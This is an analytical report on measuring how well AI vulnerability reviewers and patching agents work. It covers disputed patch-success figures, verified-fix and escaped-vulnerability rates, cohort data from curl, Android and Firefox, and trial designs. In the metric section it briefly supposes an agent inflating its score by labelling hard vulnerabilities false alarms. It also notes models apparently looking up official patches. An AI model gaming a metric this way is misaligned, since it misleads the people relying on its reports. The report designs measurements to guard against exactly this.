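In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a study in which AI models fully repaired complex vulnerabilities only 26.0% of the time. A month later the security company Trail of Bits called the benchmark misleading and gave a figure of 86%.

The study, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, used six serious flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose recent flaws, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and only ones whose official repairs touched several files, functions or code paths. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per flaw, 6,480 in all. The prompts varied on purpose, and some contained wrong information about the cause or the repair. After removing 400 attempts in which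 a model seemed to have looked for the official patch, the researchers had both models grade every patch and averaged the grades. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, no erroneous change in behaviour | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
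| Flaw not fixed, new vulnerability added, or both | 53.9% |

In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler summarises Trail of Bits's reply that some prompts had told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to test their work, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. After excluding cases where the agent appeared to have used the official repair, Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

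The complaint about misleading prompts is fair but explains only a little of the gap. 1Password reported a success rate of 15% with wrong guidance and 31% with correct guidance. The limits on testing and reasoning may also have lowered the 31% figure. In an October update, 1Password conceded that its constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce".

Most of the gap probably comes from how each company defined success. Trail of Bits's 86% counts patches that stopped one particular attack. 1Password's 26% counts only patches that closed every known attack route, added no new flaw and left correct behaviour unchanged. The same 100 patches could produce both figures if 86 stopped the supplied attack and only 26 of those were complete repairs. But the two companies counted different numbers of patches, so subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't give the share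 of incomplete repairs. PatchBench found the same kind of gap.

The flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, shows what the 86% figure doesn't settle. The program passed user input to a component that evaluates expressions and can run commands. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input, which may stop the known attack, but other input could still reach the dangerous component. A sound repair replaces that component with a restricted one. 1Password found this kind of fragility in more than a third of the patches it had counted as fixing the flaw, so even its own figures may overstate the models' success. Trail of Bits agreed that blocking an exploit isn't a full repair, as Wheeler points out.

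The 26% figure has other weaknesses. It rests on six vulnerabilities, and results varied widely among them, so even with thousands of attempts it isn't a reliable average for complex vulnerabilities in general. It also depends on the judgement of AI graders, which is less clear-cut than testing whether an exploit works. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a polemical blog post, objects that the study has no human baseline, and adds that the first human repairs were defective in both projects that can be checked from the paper. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but without a baseline the study can't show that people would have done better.

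Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the FLAWED paper for arithmetic errors and for ignoring earlier benchmarks. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, also points out that the paper's three authors had all come from there. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software, and the FLAWED paper criticises two of that project's patches.

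Neither percentage estimates how often AI repairs an ordinary vulnerability. The 26% comes from hard flaws and partly misleading instructions. The 86% is at best an upper limit for the patches it covers, since a patch that doesn't stop the known exploit can't be a full repair. PatchBench is better evidence because it covers far more vulnerabilities and tests the patches by running them, although it is also skewed towards difficult cases.

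### A verified-fix rate

A team that wants to know whether its reviewer leads to repairs could measure this:

verified-fix rate = confirmed vulnerabilities with a verified fix / all confirmed vulnerabilities that the reviewer flagged

A fix counts as verified if it meets three conditions:

1. The known exploit worked before the change and fails after it, and so do variants of the exploit.
2. The program still does what it should, according to the old tests and new ones for harmless inputs close to the attack.
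3. Someone who didn't write the patch has looked for other routes to the flaw and for new flaws, and found none.

Unlike PatchBench, a team repairing its own code has no reference repair to compare with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the old one on harmless inputs, which can reveal a change in behaviour but not whether the change was intended. If nobody can build an exploit, the team can instead test the missing protection, for example by requesting another customer's file and checking that the request is refused. A vulnerability with neither an exploit nor such a test stays in the denominator as unverified.

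The score's denominator has to include vulnerabilities whose flags someone suppressed or closed, and people who can't see the agent's verdict should decide which flags are real. Otherwise, an agent could raise its score by calling difficult vulnerabilities false alarms.

Suppose a reviewer flags 150 confirmed vulnerabilities in a quarter, and by the end none of the flags is open. Programmers and agents patched 110, suppressed 25 and closed 15 as false alarms. Of the 110 patches, 95 stop the known exploit and 66 meet all three conditions. These invented numbers support four different claims:

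| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flags resolved | 150 / 150 | 100% |
| Patches that block the exploit | 95 / 110 | 86% |
| Patches that are verified fixes | 66 / 110 | 60% |
| Verified-fix rate | 66 / 150 | 44% |

The rate covers only vulnerabilities that the reviewer flagged. If the reviewer's recall was 60%, the code had about 250 vulnerabilities that quarter, and the team has verified repairs for roughly 25% of them.

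## Whether fewer vulnerabilities reach released software

A verified repair removes a vulnerability that someone has already flagged. What puts users at risk are the vulnerabilities that nobody flagged or fixed before release, so the most important test of a reviewer is whether fewer of those get through:

escaped-vulnerability rate = vulnerabilities that a period's new code carried into a release / amount of new code in that period

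The amount of code can be measured in lines or merged changes. Each vulnerability belongs to the period when it entered the code, not when somebody reported it. Most published counts use the report date, which is easier to obtain but can make improving code look worse.

### Sorting vulnerabilities by when they entered the code

Suppose a new project adds a million lines of code a year. The code added in each of the first three years ships with 100 vulnerabilities. The team adopts an AI reviewer in 2025, and the new code ships with 80 vulnerabilities that year and 60 the next. People find about a tenth of the remaining vulnerabilities each year until 2026, when better search tools let them find half.

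| Code from | Escaped | Found in 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 33 | 67 |
| 2023 | 100 | | 10 | 9 | 8 | 37 | 64 |
| 2024 | 100 | | | 10 | 9 | 41 | 60 |
| 2025 | 80 | | | | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| 2026 | 60 | | | | | 30 | 30 |
| All | 440 | 10 | 19 | 27 | 32 | 177 | 265 |

The project's CVE count rises from 32 to 177 in the year with the safest new code.

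Grouping by year of origin (each group is a cohort) avoids that mistake but makes recent code look safer than it is. At the end of 2025, the team knew of 34 vulnerabilities in the 2022 code and only 8 in the 2025 code. Most of the newer flaws had not yet been found, so vulnerabilities appeared to have fallen by three quarters when the true drop was 20%.

Comparing cohorts at the same age gives the right answer for 2022 to 2025, when the cohorts had 10, 10, 10 and 8 known vulnerabilities in their first year. It fails for 2026, when the better tools find 30 in the first year. The team could instead run the same new tool on each year's code as it stood at release. If the tool found half of the vulnerabilities every time, the results would be 50, 50, 50, 40 and 30, which are too low but in the right proportions.

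The curl project has unusually good data for this because it records the first and last affected version of every vulnerability. In *fixed vulnerabilities were once created*, Stenberg (2021), who leads the project, plotted the 100 vulnerabilities known in April 2021 by when each first shipped. Half dated from before 2010. The average one had taken about 2,700 days to surface, so Stenberg could not tell whether code written since 2014 was better or just too new for its vulnerabilities to have been found.

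The number of known vulnerabilities in each curl release changes as people find more. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl mountain movie*, reports 206 known vulnerabilities by the end of June 2026. Version 7.34.0, from 2013, contained 101 of them, more than any other release. The number per release falls noticeably in 2016, starting with a release that had eleven fewer than the one before. That release followed an outside security audit, but Stenberg found nothing else to explain the change in trend.

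### How long vulnerabilities stay hidden

How long a team has to wait before judging a cohort depends on how long vulnerabilities usually stay hidden. Published figures vary widely:

- Li and Paxson (2017), whom *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites, calculated a median for each project they studied. The middle value was 438 days.
- GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gives a typical figure of 218 weeks, or a little over four years. It warns that this is probably too long, because many records say only that a flaw affects every version up to the fixed one.
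- In curl, the average is about eight years and the median six to seven, according to Stenberg, in *more views on curl vulnerabilities*.

All of these figures leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, some of which are very old.

Google (2024) models lifetimes as exponential, meaning that a constant share of the remaining vulnerabilities disappears each year. If the average lifetime is τ years, the share that has surfaced after t years is 1 − e^(−t/τ). Google calculates that five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, using lifetimes from Android and Chromium, or 3.4 times fewer, using those that Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) measured in open-source projects. These ratios imply average lifetimes of 2.5 and about 4.1 years. The model then gives the following shares:

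| Average lifetime | Surfaced after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Android and Chromium) | 33% | 70% | 86% |
| 4.1 years (open-source projects) | 22% | 52% | 71% |
| 8 years (curl) | 12% | 31% | 46% |

A team that adopted a reviewer in January and found vulnerabilities as slowly as curl has would know about only an eighth of that month's escaped vulnerabilities a year later. If AI tools find vulnerabilities sooner, the wait would be shorter, but comparisons with older cohorts would no longer be fair.

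New software can also go through a period before anyone discloses its first vulnerability. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) calls this the honeymoon effect. The exponential model doesn't include this delay, so it may overstate how many vulnerabilities are disclosed in the first year.

### Whether searching uses up the supply

Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities leaves noticeably fewer for attackers, which is the usual justification for searching for them. Fixing fifty hardly changes an attacker's chance of finding another if the program has a nearly endless supply. If the supply is limited, discoveries should become rarer over time, but the available data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

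*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) examined how often different people find the same vulnerability. If rediscovery is frequent, fixes often remove vulnerabilities that attackers would have found. The paper also estimated how quickly vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system were running out. Ozment later added a note saying that a larger dataset showed the decline starting later and proceeding more slowly.

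That dataset comes from *Milk or Wine* (2006), in which Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD through fifteen versions over 7.5 years. They separated "foundational" code, which was there at the start and never changed, from everything added later. Foundational code is a good test of depletion because no new vulnerabilities can enter code that nobody edits. They concluded that OpenBSD was becoming more secure with age.

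Ozment and Schechter's figures are less encouraging about new code. Foundational code made up 61% of the lines in the latest version, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been present from the start. The newer code therefore had about its proportional share of known vulnerabilities, even though people had less time to find them. Each version's new code had at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines, but they pointed out that these densities would rise as more reports came in.

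Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both programs became more secure with time, but today's developers "do not necessarily produce more secure code". A program can become more secure because its old code improves, even if its new code is no more secure than before.

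None of this fully answers Rescorla, because the rate of discovery also depends on effort. A constant rate could mean the supply of vulnerabilities is endless or that more people are searching a shrinking supply, and a falling rate could mean people have lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 vulnerability reports from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and smaller numbers from two other projects. At Mozilla, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of fixes may therefore depend as much on staffing as on the code.

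This evidence suggests that vulnerabilities in unchanged code do run out, but slowly. An AI tool that searches old code could speed that up. A pull request reviewer is instead meant to reduce the number of new vulnerabilities that enter the code, and this evidence doesn't show that it does.

### Android's memory-safety record

Android provides an example of a convincing outcome measure, although it involved a change in programming languages, not AI review. Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin, which, unlike C and C++, prevent most memory errors. The team left most of the old code in place.

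Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) counts the vulnerabilities in Android's monthly security bulletins, which cover critical and high-severity flaws that Google found or learned about through its reward programme. The 2024 figures come from Google's later post, and the 2025 share comes from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The last column is approximate and was calculated for this report from the other two.

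| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | | under 20% | |

These counts are by report date, so they have the weakness described above, but the last column makes it less likely that the improvement is false. If people had searched Android less, the number of other vulnerabilities should have fallen too, but it roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. Researchers might have moved from memory errors to other flaws, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 80%.

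Several other facts support Google's explanation:

- The languages prevent this specific kind of error, and the decline is in this kind of error.
- The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors closely followed the share of new code in unsafe languages.
- Google also improved its fuzzing and other defences for C and C++, but it says that other projects with the same tools saw no comparable shift.
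- The result matches what the lifetimes predict. Google simulated a growing program with an average lifetime of 2.5 years and a ten-year move to safe languages. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell steeply even though the total amount of unsafe code kept growing, because that code was getting older and people were removing its flaws.

The strongest evidence compares the code directly. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically for C and C++. The Rust code is younger, so some of its flaws may not have surfaced. But even if people had found only an eighth of them, as in the first year of curl's code, the density would still be hundreds of times lower. An estimate based on one case is imprecise, but the upper limit of its 95%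 interval is still only about 1.1 per million lines.

The decline also matters more than you would guess from the totals, because in 2022 memory errors were 36% of the vulnerabilities in the bulletins but 86% of the critical ones.

The total number of Android vulnerabilities does not show the improvement. It stayed at around 20 a month from 2019 to 2022, and the March 2026 update fixed 129, the most in one month since April 2018, according to CyberScoop's *Google addresses actively exploited Qualcomm zero-day* (2026).

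An AI reviewer may catch flaws of any type, with varying success, so no category is left unaffected to serve as a comparison. A team could make a comparison like Android's by restricting its reviewer to one type, such as injection flaws, and checking whether those became rarer while other vulnerabilities did not.

### Firefox and curl in 2026

Firefox 148, released in February 2026, fixed 22 CVEs that Anthropic's Claude had found, 14 of them high-severity (SC Media, 2026). Two months later, Mozilla said that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The increase must come from better or more extensive searching, because the code can't have become twelve times worse in two months.

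Even for a single release, the count depends on how a vulnerability is defined. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that Firefox 150 addressed just over 40 CVEs and that the official advisory credits Claude with only three. It infers that many of the 271 were minor or not exploitable. That may be right, but Mozilla also tends to group several internally found memory bugs under one CVE, which would lower the CVE count without making the bugs less serious.

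Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes these bugs as latent, meaning they were already in the code. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) also refers to hundreds of "previously hidden vulnerabilities". Fixing them benefits anyone who installs the update. Searching existing code reduces the backlog, but the number of fixes doesn't measure how much backlog remains or how many new vulnerabilities enter with each release. A series of equally thorough searches that found fewer and fewer old flaws would be evidence that the backlog is running out.

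Stenberg's posts about curl together cover a longer period. The figures below combine several of these posts, and some of the dates are calculated from the stated lengths of the release cycles.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed | Total since the project began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 8 | 188 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 | 206 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 9 | 215 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 22 | 237 |

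The maintainers refused to take vulnerability reports in July because they needed a rest, so the drop from 18 to 9 is weak evidence of progress. The next release had fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. One of them, which Anthropic found with an AI scanner, was the first high-severity vulnerability in curl since 2023. In some circumstances it let a malicious server run code on the user's machine.

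By November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than three times the 24 in 2016, which had long been its busiest year. In April, Stenberg had expected close to 50 (*Approaching zero bugs?*, 2026). The increase probably reflects more reporting rather than suddenly careless programming, since reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all of them involved AI.

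The rules for counting also changed. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The curl project had recently raised its requirements for classifying a bug as a low-severity vulnerability, because AI tools kept finding problems that occur only with combinations of options nobody is likely to use. Some of the 36 bugs might have received a CVE a year earlier. If curl's vulnerability count falls in 2027, the stricter rule may explain part of the drop. A fair comparison would apply one standard to both years, or count only vulnerabilities of medium severity and above.

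Stenberg proposes the age of each vulnerability at discovery as a better test of depletion than the yearly count. If tools had found nearly all the old vulnerabilities, new reports would concern only recent code, and the average age would fall towards zero. Stenberg had already checked the ages of 64 vulnerabilities in 2017 (Stenberg (2017), in *keep finding old security problems*). In April 2026, neither the age nor the number of bugs the project fixed had begun to fall, and Stenberg wrote, "I don't think we are close to zero bugs yet".

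This test can detect that old vulnerabilities have nearly run out, but it can't be used to judge a reviewer of new code. In the invented project above, the average age at discovery rises from 1.4 years in 2025 to 2.0 in 2026, partly because better tools uncover old flaws and partly because the new code contains fewer flaws. A successful reviewer would therefore raise the average age.

In the 2026 campaigns, AI found real vulnerabilities in heavily examined software, and the projects fixed them, but this doesn't yet show that less vulnerable code is reaching users. The curl project also uses AI tools to check new changes before release, so the inflow of new vulnerabilities and the search for existing ones changed at about the same time, and the yearly counts can't separate the two effects.

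### Trials that could isolate a reviewer's effect

Separating a reviewer's effect from everything else that changes requires randomly choosing which code it reviews. There are several ways to do this.

A company could run the reviewer on every pull request but show programmers its findings on only a randomly chosen half. It could withhold the other findings until after the merge, then show them to programmers before the code shipped, so that no known flaw reached users. The trial would then measure the number of vulnerabilities at merge, not in released software.

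Under this design, both groups get the same empty report when the reviewer has no findings, so auditors can concentrate on the changes it flagged. They should still check a sample of unflagged changes, because a finding in one change may prompt someone to notice a flaw in another, which would otherwise go uncounted.

The weakness is that the same people work on both kinds of change. A programmer who learns from the reviewer's comments will write safer code in both, which makes the reviewer look less useful than it is. Programmers may also become careless in both because they rely on the reviewer, and comparing the groups would not reveal that either. Randomising whole teams avoids most of this, but requires much more data because a team's changes resemble each other.

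In a staggered rollout, every team eventually gets the reviewer, in random order. Suppose three of twelve teams start each quarter. In the second quarter, six teams have the reviewer and six don't, and both groups face the same new coding agents and deadlines. This design is easier to get approved because no team goes without the reviewer permanently. But if programmers need months to learn to use it, the last teams to start will provide little evidence about its full effect.

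Whatever the study design, the results should include every change assigned to the reviewer, even if the reviewer crashed or the programmer ignored it. A study that left those changes out would measure the tool under ideal conditions.

#### Finding the escaped vulnerabilities

A blind re-audit is faster than waiting for CVEs, which could take years. The company mixes merged changes from both groups, removes all review comments, and has independent auditors search the changes for vulnerabilities using the same procedure.

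The auditor should not be the same model as the reviewer. Suppose each group starts with 100 vulnerable changes, and the reviewer catches 50 of the 100 in its group, which programmers then fix. If the same model audits both groups and makes the same judgements, it finds 50 vulnerable changes in the unreviewed group and none in the reviewed group, an apparent reduction of 100% when the true reduction is 50%. An auditor that finds 40% of all vulnerabilities, whether or not the reviewer can recognise them, would find 40 in the unreviewed group and 20 in the reviewed group, which gives the correct reduction. Since different models miss many of the same vulnerabilities, even another company's model would probably exaggerate the effect somewhat, so the audit should include people, fuzzers or attempts to exploit the code.

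Growth in AI-written code can also leave users less safe even when the reviewer works. If coding agents double the number of changes while the reviewer cuts the rate of vulnerable ones by 30%, the number of escaped vulnerabilities still rises by 40%. A trial should report both the rate and the total. It should also check whether programmers in the reviewed group start to submit more code or split it into smaller changes, since either would alter the denominator of the rate.

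#### How many changes a trial needs

Escaped vulnerabilities are rare, so a trial needs many changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of changes in which the trial finds an escaped vulnerability, without and with the reviewer. If the reviewer halves the share from 1% to 0.5%, n is about 4,700. The table shows how other assumptions change this.

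| Vulnerable changes without the reviewer | Reduction | Share of vulnerabilities that the trial finds | Changes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | All | 4,700 |
| 1% | 30% | All | 14,700 |
| 1% | 50% | 40%, by re-audit | 11,700 |
| 1% | 50% | 12%, by waiting a year | 39,200 |
| 0.1% | 50% | All | 47,000 |

A trial has to find about 70 escaped vulnerabilities in total to detect a 50% reduction, whatever the base rate. Detecting a 30% reduction requires about 250.

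Randomising teams raises the number of changes required. If each team contributes 200 changes and the correlation between changes from the same team is 0.01, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.01, or about three. The figure in the first row would then be about 14,000 changes per group, or about 70 teams.

The re-audit in the third row covers 23,400 changes. At the $0.44 per review that Yang and colleagues estimated for Claude Opus 5.5, running the model on all of them would cost about $10,000. Checking its findings would cost far more, because at one finding per change and 15 minutes per finding, people would need 5,850 hours. The design described above, which runs the reviewer on every change but hides its findings on a random half, would reduce this work because auditors could skip most of the unflagged changes.

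curl merges about 11 commits a day, or 4,000 a year. Even if each counted as a separate change and auditors missed nothing, the smallest trial in the table would take the project more than two years. GitHub, whose Copilot has done 60 million reviews, handles enough changes for the largest.
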